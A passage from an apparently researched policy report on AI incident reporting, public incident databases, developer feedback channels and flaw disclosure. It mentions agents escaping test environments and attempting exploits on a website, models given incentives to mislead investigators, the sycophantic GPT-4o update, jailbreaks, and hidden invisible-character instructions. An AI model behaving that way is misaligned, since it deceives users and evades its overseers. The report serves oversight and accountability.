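Leading developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects: exploitable weaknesses, such as jailbreaks; threats to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. An agent that breaks its limits without any attacker doesn't fit neatly under any of these, though members could presumably discuss the weakness that allowed this.

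The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting and wants it kept separate from information sharing. It describes sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions so that everyone can learn, whereas an incident report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. It warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against setting deadlines too short for a thorough analysis.

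The first warning is reasonable. If telling a rival about a new jailbreak also started a 72-hour reporting deadline, a company's lawyers would want to approve every message. The second is less convincing. A developer can send a short notice first and the analysis later, as the EU's rules already allow. An affected company can't wait for the analysis before it changes its passwords.

### Participation depends on the company

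The companies with the most to hide may choose not to take part in a voluntary scheme. A developer that reports ten incidents can also look more dangerous than a rival that had fifty and reported none.

Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent for voluntary reporting. In 2021 Harvard's Belfer Center convened more than 70 experts to discuss an investigative body for cyber incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. According to the workshop's report, companies had few reasons to report incidents voluntarily, and attempts to add incentives had not significantly increased disclosure. The low enrolment in the federal patient safety database, described in the previous section, also suggests that voluntary schemes may attract few participants.

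Even a willing company can report only the incidents it detects, so a promise of confidentiality does not help with those it misses. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress that these companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

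Defenders of voluntary reporting can argue that it is faster to set up. The agencies published their practices within months of the incidents that prompted them. Congress ordered mandatory reporting of cyber incidents for critical infrastructure in 2022, but Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. A voluntary form was better than nothing during those four years. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary reports, but not for relying on them permanently.

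### What confidentiality costs other people

Confidential reports help outsiders only if someone publishes the lessons. NASA does this for aviation, so a student pilot can read thousands of reports of other people's mistakes for free. The Forum's channels serve its members, so a hospital choosing an AI agent can't use them to learn that a similar agent deleted another hospital's files. The Belfer Center's participants disagreed about whether an investigator's findings on cyber incidents should be public or confidential by default. The choice is harder for AI because so few companies are involved that an anonymous summary may have to leave out the details another developer would need.

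The people and companies that an agent has harmed have a stronger claim. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed". This criticism has a lot of merit, because the guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents. A victim's protection therefore depends on whether the developer has agreed to follow it, noticed the incident and worked out whom it affected.

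The guidance does mention affected parties twice, in the practice on coordinating with them and in the channel for their reports. A developer can also tell the victim what happened while keeping its internal analysis confidential. A company whose server an agent entered needs the dates, the accounts involved and a list of what the agent copied, but not the engineers' emails about whose fault it was. A law could require that factual notice and leave the analysis confidential, which would answer most of Parnes's criticism while doing little to discourage candour.

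### Legal protection for prompt reports

As Hoefer explains, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use them to prove what the company knew. Asking companies to be candid without reducing this legal risk mostly benefits those whose lawyers limit what they disclose.

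The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from liability when they shared information about threats. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, by lawyers who worked on the Act's passage, describes an official review that found such sharing worked but still faced obstacles. When a House subcommittee wanted to extend these protections to incident reports, Miller (2021) told it that reporting an incident is different from sharing threat information. Sharing threat information helps others prevent an attack, whereas an incident report describes one that has already happened, possibly through the reporter's own fault.

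The 2022 law on critical infrastructure goes further, although its reporting rule isn't yet in force. The law keeps the report itself out of court and generally stops regulators from acting against the company based on information they obtained only through the report. Plaintiffs can still get the company's ordinary records, including logs and emails that predate the report. A similar rule for AI would let developers write frankly without taking away the evidence victims need. Companies covered by the 2022 law will have to report, so legal protection doesn't require a voluntary scheme.

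Protection from penalties, as in GovAI's safe harbours, is riskier. The pilots' conditions are a sensible starting point: the company must report promptly, and must not have acted deliberately or be a repeat offender. The waiver should cover only government penalties and leave victims free to sue. Outside researchers who find flaws need a different protection, mainly against legal threats from developers.

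The exception for accidents is harder to copy. A pilot knows immediately whether she has had an accident, and so whether her report is protected, but a developer whose agent has copied a customer's files may not find out for months whether anyone used them to steal money. If reports lost protection whenever harm emerged later, a careful lawyer would advise developers to delay reporting. The law could avoid this by basing protection on what the developer knew, or should have known, on the day it sent the report.

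## The case for public databases and reports from affected people

Legal protection may make a company more open about failures it knows about, but it never learns of some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The pictures spread through the students' messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, and its maker had little reason to notice a problem because the software had worked as intended. Only the girls and the people around them were in a position to report the harm.

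Supporters of public reporting want a record that anyone can read and add to, and they doubt that companies would fill it on their own, because candid reports carry legal risk. McGregor (2026) reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that product liability law is reaching further into the digital world. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

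McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to build and share their own collections. Eight years later, that mostly hasn't happened. Many companies keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, but they stay inside the company.

### How an account becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database is the most carefully edited of the three main public collections. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The editors don't decide whether the allegation is true.

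In Incident 1828, the process worked as its founder intended. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch published its own account, which the AI Incident Database listed in mid-November. The account doesn't name the models, because Epoch hadn't verified which ones were involved.

Anyone can submit such an account through a form that asks for the source's address, title, author, date and full text. An editor first checks whether the database already covers the event and, if so, adds the source to the existing entry. Otherwise, the editor checks whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without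 it. The editor then writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer and the people harmed where the sources support it.

A danger that hasn't yet led to an event is classed separately as an "issue". Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Under the same rule, answers blocked by a chatbot's filter would not count.

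Anyone can submit to the database, but few submissions seem to come from people who have been hurt. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, and most contributors pass on articles they happen to read.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. "Sudden" doesn't fit well with a case like a lending model that rejects applicants for years, but the repository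 also records controversies, which may include such cases.

AIAAIC asks people using its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, to say what happened and when, and to give their real names. It promises confidentiality and reviews submissions against its user guide. It is especially interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies caused partly by secrecy about a system. In July 2024, AIAAIC restricted its repository's data on the impact of incidents to "Premium" members.

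The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the steps:

1. A news intelligence platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
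3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles becomes the label for the event.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor uses the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, and the OECD doesn't verify the articles. The OECD was still developing a way for the public to submit incidents when it published the method.

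| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Alleged harm and near harm | Incidents and controversies, including potential harm | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible harm ("hazards") |
| Main sources | Submissions, mostly news articles | News, legal and regulatory material, and public submissions | An automated news feed |
| Who decides | Human editors | Reviewers with a user guide | Language models |
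| Public submissions | Yes, including anonymous ones | Yes, with a real name | In development when the method was published |
| Allegations | Labelled as alleged or reported | Checked against the user guide's criteria | Taken from the press without verification |
| Latest size | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | No comparable recent figure | About 19,660 entries in early December 2026 |

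### Why the totals differ so much

The OECD's monitor is growing much faster than the AI Incident Database. It had about 18,712 entries at the end of October, according to the OECD, and gained about 950 over the next five weeks, or roughly 27 a day. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, or fewer than two a day.

Much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. In early December 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included Bill Gates's warning to Congress about jobs and cyberattacks, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, and Tesla's hopes for self-driving cars. The monitor also had two entries on the same day for a single fall in the price of Bitcoin. Atherton and McGregor's rules exclude forecasts and general warnings, so none of these would normally count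 as an incident in their database.

Duplicates are hard to avoid because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. After that, a new article is likely to become a separate entry. Coverage of Angela Lipps's wrongful arrest ran from her time in jail to her lawsuit, so a case like hers could easily appear several times.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor gave 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database, which is about a tenth the size, gave 14 matches, eight of which were individual cases. The comparison is rough because the two searches weren't identical, but the smaller database produced twice as many usable cases.

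Databases also differ in how they label events. In December 2026 a scammer used AI-generated photographs to try to get money from an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, but bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any. The OECD's monitor listed this as an incident, though the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm. The event would probably be classed as near harm in the AI Incident Database, whose guide has an almost identical example. The OECD's monitor also listed as an incident an event in which AI had prevented harm. Counts made from the downloaded entries will include these mistakes.

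### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

Jiao and colleagues used all three collections to study harm to people under 18. They kept an event if AI was materially involved, a child was affected, and the report had enough detail to classify. That gave them 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

Two members of the team read each incident and recorded one kind of harm to the child, one kind of wider social harm, and one main failure. Harm to dignity and identity was the most common individual harm, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409. Restrictions on a child's freedom accounted for 135, and physical harm for 85. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total.

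In 779 incidents (59%), the main failure was in how people and organisations had deployed or governed the system. One example is Snap's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Deliberate misuse or improper use accounted for 297 incidents, technical failures of the model for 196, and mishandled data for 59. If these proportions are roughly right, a reporting duty that covers only developers would leave out many of the organisations best placed to prevent harm to children.

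However, these proportions are uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Agreement on the type of harm was somewhat better, at 0.73. The coders also had to assign a single failure to each incident, which led to some odd choices. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The team coded this as a technical failure, but nobody had checked the alert before the police responded, so a different team could reasonably have blamed the school's procedure.

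Jiao and colleagues also didn't record which company built or deployed each system, so the data can't show who should have reported what. They describe their figures as counts of published incidents, not estimates of how often children come to harm. Since 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which relies on press coverage, the study also depends on what the press covers.

It contains no child's own account, which is its most awkward limitation for anyone who values these databases as a way for affected people to be heard. Every entry came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

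### Harm that never makes the news

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an event has to get through before it reaches a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and report it to others. The report then has to be picked up and judged to fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the remaining cases survived each one, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

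The cases that reach public databases aren't a random sample. If an American chatbot produces a shocking reply that goes viral and its maker apologises, the case has a good chance of being included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

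Chatbots and self-harm are a frequent subject of news stories, yet the databases contain only a handful of individual cases. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 included a bad response to someone who was thinking about suicide or self-harm. The estimate could be far off because they had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even a hundredth of it would be 40,000 conversations. For harm this private, surveys and data from the companies are likely to be more informative than any collection of news stories.

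Journalists' interests also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others rose and then fell, or declined. A theme may get less coverage because the systems involved have become safer or only because the problem has become familiar.

Atherton and McGregor concede most of this. They warn in their guide that the database probably over-represents rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and that harm inside private organisations or in routine administration is easy to miss. They tell editors to look for local and non-English sources and, judging by recent entries, some do. In November 2026 the database added a notice from Slovenia's medical chamber about a fake video of a surgeon selling "detox" water, and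 one from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall.

The database's defenders also argue that it is useful without being a complete count. An engineer can learn from it that a certain kind of failure has happened, and how, but not how common it is. This is a good answer to critics who want to discard the data. It doesn't help the credit applicants, because editors can't find stories that nobody wrote, even if they search in more languages.

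### When the allegation is wrong, or nobody suspects AI

Public reports can wrongly blame AI. A politician may dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake, and a customer may blame an algorithm for a clerk's decision. The OECD's monitor is poorly protected against such errors. In one case, the OECD's models labelled an account of AI-related job losses as an incident, even though their output described it as "unverified and anonymous".

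The AI Incident Database has better safeguards. Its editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" until a court or regulator makes a finding or the company admits the event, and a settlement without an admission doesn't change this. They are not allowed to guess the developer from the style of an output or a product's popularity. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they can reclassify or remove the entry. They also leave out private victims' names when the names add nothing.

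Public databases can mark unproven claims with "allegedly," as careful newspapers do, but the company named still suffers some damage, and the word is lost when somebody turns the entries into a chart.

Public databases probably miss real incidents more often than they include false ones. A job applicant who gets a rejection letter may not know that software ranked her last, so she has nothing to report. Even if she suspects it, database volunteers can't make the employer confirm it.

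Funding is another constraint. In January 2026 the organisation behind the AI Incident Database began a one-year trial of partnerships with AI safety and compliance firms, which get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". There is no sign that the arrangement has changed any entry. But the partners have a commercial interest in what companies worry about, and a publicly funded database wouldn't depend on them.

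### A public channel run by government

A government channel could take reports of incidents that no journalist has covered, and an agency with legal powers could ask an employer whether it used AI. Bommasani and colleagues argue for adverse-event reporting partly because even perfectly designed safety rules won't prevent every serious harm.

A consumer protection case supports their view that existing legal powers will sometimes be enough. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them, an example Jiao and colleagues cite. The agency didn't need an AI law to do this, and a parent could begin a complaint about a voice assistant the same way as one about a faulty toy.

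Bommasani and colleagues also point out that thresholds for such rules can depend on how many people use a system instead of how much computation went into it. Usage thresholds would suit public reporting better, because a model built with little computation but used in a popular app can hurt more people than a computation-heavy model that hardly anybody uses.

In an October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computation can't deal with AI agents at all. They would instead judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads". The model's developer wouldn't see such an attack, and whoever released the worm would be unlikely to report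 it, so the owners of the infected machines would be the first to know.

The memo calls for common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. Matias and Zhang also warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them. If so, outside evidence of what an agent did, such as server logs from a company it broke into, deserves more weight than the agent's explanation.

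McGregor is more cautious about what governments can achieve. Governments have collected data on security vulnerabilities for decades, and companies broadly accept this. Data on harm is different because it can increase a company's legal liability. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which collects reports of dangerous products, had to fight for the power to publish them, and that power is still contested. No agency has a comparable tradition of tracking harm from software. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and widen the scope later. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible way to do this. The bill would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting.

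Starting with security may well be the easiest way to get a law passed, but it would leave out most of the people this case is meant to help. Neither the girls in Almendralejo nor Angela Lipps suffered a security breach. The citizen reports that Dixon and Frase propose would cover them from the start, though an agency would have to sort through many weak or mistaken claims.

Jiao and colleagues want any official scheme to record a child's age band, the setting, and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. Without that last field, the Almendralejo pictures would look like a problem with the app's users. A public form should also accept "I don't know" for which system was involved, and leave the agency to find out.

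## How complaints and flaw reports reach developers

A public database can record a chatbot's dangerous answer, but only the companies behind the chatbot can prevent it from recurring. Some people therefore want reports to go first to whoever can repair the system. This saves time, because an engineer at the company might reproduce the fault the same afternoon, while a regulator has to work out which company built the product, ask it for information and wait for a reply as people keep using the product.

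Supporters of this route also want developers to accept reports of flaws before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a nurse finds that a chatbot recommends the wrong dose whenever she words a question a certain way. She can demonstrate the flaw before it harms a patient, but she needs to know where to report it, and someone at the developer has to act on her report.

### A wrong answer at a hospital

In an invented case, a hospital offers discharged patients a chatbot for their questions. A small vendor built the chatbot on a large developer's model, which the vendor pays to use over the internet. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the chatbot says she can. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Her pharmacist stops her when she tries to buy the ibuprofen.

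The patient has the chatbot's answer on her phone and now knows it was wrong. She probably doesn't know who built the chatbot or whose model it runs on. The answer may have had a thumbs-down button under it, but she had no reason to press it at the time because the answer was the one she wanted. She isn't required to tell anyone, and many cases like hers would go unreported.

If she rings the hospital, whoever answers may log a complaint, apologise and close it. If the complaint reaches a doctor, they will see the danger and may be able to read the conversation, but they won't be able to find out why the chatbot said what it did. The EU AI Act requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents, but that duty wouldn't apply, because the pharmacist prevented one. A hospital that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should ask its supplier for a correction. Otherwise much depends on the contract,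 and one that deals only with outages may have no category for dangerous advice from a chatbot that was working normally.

The vendor can also see its standing instructions to the model, any records the software looked up, the exact text it sent and what came back. It needs all of this to find the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, separate faults in the system itself, such as bad training data, from problems in its surroundings, such as a tool that doesn't respond. Either can lead the agent to misread a situation or decide badly. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent gives generic advice whenever usage limits stop it from looking up the customer's orders. The hospital's chatbot may likewise have failed to fetch the patient's medication list, or the model may have learned something false about ibuprofen. The patient would see the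 same answer in both cases, but the vendor would have to fix the failed lookup and the developer would have to fix the model.

Even if the fault is in the model, the vendor can protect its own customers within an hour by adding an instruction never to advise on painkillers. Every other product built on the model keeps the flaw, and the developer never hears of it. The vendor has reasons not to report it, because a useful report would include a patient's health information and tell an important supplier that the vendor's product had given dangerous advice. This may be the worst place for a report to stop, since everyone involved now believes the problem is solved.

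The developer could retrain the model and check whether it makes similar mistakes with other drugs, but the developer knows the least about the patient. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told the researchers that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use the models and for what. A cloud company may also sit between the vendor and the developer, which adds one more place where a report can stop.

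Ezell and colleagues want deployers as well as developers to keep logs and give them to investigators on request. Contracts could require similar sharing for ordinary reports. The hospital's contract could require the vendor to forward any answer that a clinician judges dangerous, along with the full prompt and the model version but without the patient's name. The version matters because the developer may have changed the model since. At least six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, don't publish how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for a vendor to identify which version failed.

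### What happens inside the developer

Developers learn about faults through several channels, and a report's chances depend a good deal on which one it comes through.

Ratings are the easiest feedback for users to give. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in aggregate when it tests a new model on a small share of users. Developers can tell from these aggregates that people like the new model less than the old one, but not that one thumbs-down came from a patient who nearly took the wrong drug.

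Users can explain a problem in a support ticket, email or web form. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found several such channels. Anthropic has an email address for users' safety concerns. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a channel for reporting harmful behaviour that breaks its policies. Microsoft requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting feedback and dealing with problems after release.

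Developers also look for users who break their rules. In its GPT-4 documentation, which Wan and colleagues quote, OpenAI described using human reviewers and automated classifiers to find violations, which could lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI gave much less detail about enforcement in its documentation for o3, a 2025 model. Such systems can help stop someone who is trying to make a weapon, but they don't address cases like that of the hospital's patient, who broke no rules.

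Automated monitoring of a model's text usually comes in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine the conversations those filters flag. Other software periodically searches stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed. A polite, confident, but incorrect sentence about ibuprofen could easily pass through all of these layers because it looks like thousands of correct ones.

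People catch some of what the monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, but only 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents had little to do with harm. Among the serious incidents studied closely, 85.5% involved slow service or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or malfunctioning content filters.

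However, users often had to report the invalid output themselves. Monitors built for ordinary cloud software check for errors and delays, so they miss a bad answer that the model returns promptly and without an error message. Chen and colleagues partly blame the immaturity of the services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Monitoring has probably improved since early 2024, so users may now have to report such output less often.

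Once a report arrives, somebody has to decide how serious it is and who should deal with it. At Microsoft, 90.7% of alerts from automated monitors went to the right team the first time, partly because each alert includes the name of the service that failed. Reports from people were vaguer, and 14.3% of those about generative AI had to move from one team to another.

How severity is rated is a bigger problem for the hospital's report. The high-severity incidents in Microsoft's system typically disrupted service for many customers. By that standard, a wrong answer to one patient is low-severity, even though it could have killed her, and low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve. To catch harm, a developer needs to consider how bad the outcome could have been as well as how many customers noticed.

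### Patch, filter, rollback or retraining

Engineers under pressure usually deal with the symptoms of a failure before its cause. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents by changing code. They improvised a fix in 22.4% and went back to an earlier version of the software or its settings in 15.2%. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. In 10%, the fix was up to a customer or partner, for instance when engineers advised a customer to reword its prompts or switch to a more stable model.

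These figures describe how Microsoft got its services working again, and retraining a model isn't among the categories. For the hospital's chatbot, each kind of repair has a drawback. A filter on questions about ibuprofen could be ready within hours, but it would also block questions from patients who can take the drug safely. Rolling back to last month's model helps only if that model answered correctly, and it discards every improvement made since. Retraining could correct the underlying error, but it takes longer, and Ezell and colleagues cite research in which targeted edits to a model made it worse at unrelated tasks.

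A developer can combine these by adding a filter now and retraining the model later. But the filter may make the problem look solved, as the vendor's added instruction did.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

User feedback can also make a model worse. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

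OpenAI says that after a model has learned from example answers, the company has it respond to prompts and scores the responses with "reward signals" for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI says such ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

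Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

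The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode is good evidence that a developer can act quickly. OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days, before a report under a 15-day deadline would have been due. No regulator could have done it faster, and a database entry alone would not have changed the model.

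Thumbs-up ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, but they record whether someone liked an answer, which is a poor test of whether it was good for them. The patient in the invented case might well have given the chatbot a thumbs-up, and a developer that trained on her rating would have made the dangerous answer slightly more likely. Although the testers' comments were vaguer than the ratings, they were more accurate.

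All of this comes from OpenAI, which was explaining its own mistake and qualified its claims about the causes with "may have" and "likely". Ezell and colleagues use the episode to show how poorly anyone understands which training choices produce bad behaviour, since the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some models first with volunteers. In a shorter post in the days after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may do less for someone who has come to rely on a chatbot that always agrees with them, because that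 person could stay satisfied for years.

### Disclosing a flaw

Software security has well-developed practices for reporting flaws before they cause harm. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Many companies also run "bug bounties", which pay for such reports. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says generative AI has no comparable norms.

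*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes to how AI flaws are reported. Researchers would file flaw reports on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the researchers legally. There would also be a way to send each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

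Some AI flaws do behave like ordinary bugs. Chen and colleagues describe characters that don't appear on a user's screen but that a language model can read. An attacker could use them to hide instructions in text. Microsoft's engineers fixed this with a few lines of code that remove the characters from every request.

A chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen is harder to report than an ordinary software bug. A chatbot asked the same question ten times may get it wrong three times, so a report has to include how often the failure happens as well as how to reproduce it. A standard form would have a field for this. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a flaw. A password leak clearly does, but people can reasonably disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be. The person who finds the flaw may be a pharmacist with no technical training, and Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been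 little work on helping such people report.

Retraining may make a wrong answer rarer without eliminating it, so the person who reported the flaw should get to test the new version, preferably with questions that weren't in the original report.

Sending reports to several developers makes sense because models share weaknesses. A jailbreak often works on competitors' models too, and several models might give the same wrong answer about warfarin if their developers trained them on the same bad medical website. Ordinarily, the researcher would have to find out which models are affected and contact each company separately. A central body could do this for her, but more people would then see the details before anyone had a fix. That matters a great deal for a jailbreak but hardly at all for a wrong answer about painkillers.

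### What bounty programmes accept

Current bounties mostly reward security research. The frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed describe bounty programmes at Microsoft and xAI for security problems, and private ones at Anthropic for weaknesses in its models and security. Anthropic's framework also mentions bounties for jailbreaks. None of the bounty descriptions in the review mentions ordinary wrong answers to people who asked in good faith.

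Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, reviewed 13 model providers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found that the providers prioritize feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns, and that voluntary incident reports tend to cover security and overlook harm to users and society.

This is understandable, because companies already had security teams and bounty programmes before they had chatbots, and a reviewer can check fairly quickly whether a break-in works. Developers could not afford a bounty for every wrong answer, since large models produce them every day. But a developer could pay for reports of a narrower class of flaw, such as repeatable errors about dangerous drug combinations, and have pharmacists judge the entries. Without something like that, the programmes reward only people who attack the model, not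 those who relied on it.

### Which developers publish a channel

The latest edition of the transparency index, from December 2025, asks seven questions about monitoring after release. They cover whether a company discloses:

- a public bug bounty that includes the model;
- a process for outsiders to report flaws in the model;
- its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers;
- major security incidents;
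- incidents of misuse;
- its coordination with governments;
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they say.

The companies met 43% of these criteria on average. IBM met all seven, Writer six, AI21 Labs five and Mistral three, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney met none. The table compares the index with Sidhu and colleagues' review for the six companies that appear in both.

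| Developer | Index criteria met, out of seven | Reporting channel in its safety framework | Bug bounty in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 3 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| xAI | 0 | Not mentioned | Unclear |

Of the other five developers in the review, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA describe a reporting channel, while Cohere and Magic don't. In total, eight of the 11 frameworks clearly describe a bounty and only six clearly describe a reporting channel, although a framework may omit a channel that exists elsewhere on the company's website.

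The two sources don't always agree. Sidhu and colleagues mention a disclosure programme with bounties at xAI, which scored zero in the index. The programme is for security issues, so it may not cover flaws in the model, which the index requires. xAI was also one of six companies that didn't submit reports, so Wan and colleagues compiled those entries themselves and may have missed something. Anthropic, another of the six, lost the point for bug bounties because it doesn't publish key terms of its programme.

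Neither source gives response times. The index's seven questions don't cover how soon a company replies to a report, what share of reports it answers or how many lead to a change, so even IBM's perfect score doesn't show that a report to IBM would get a reply or lead to a change. Five of the index's eight authors, including Longpre, also signed the flaw-disclosure proposal, which helps explain why the questions focus on bounties and researchers. Future editions could easily add questions about replies.

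Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* asks providers to publish how users submit feedback, what kinds of feedback the providers receive and what they do with it. In its 2026 report, the coalition rated progress on this as moderate, both among the leading companies and in the rest of the field.

### Why reports go unsent or unanswered

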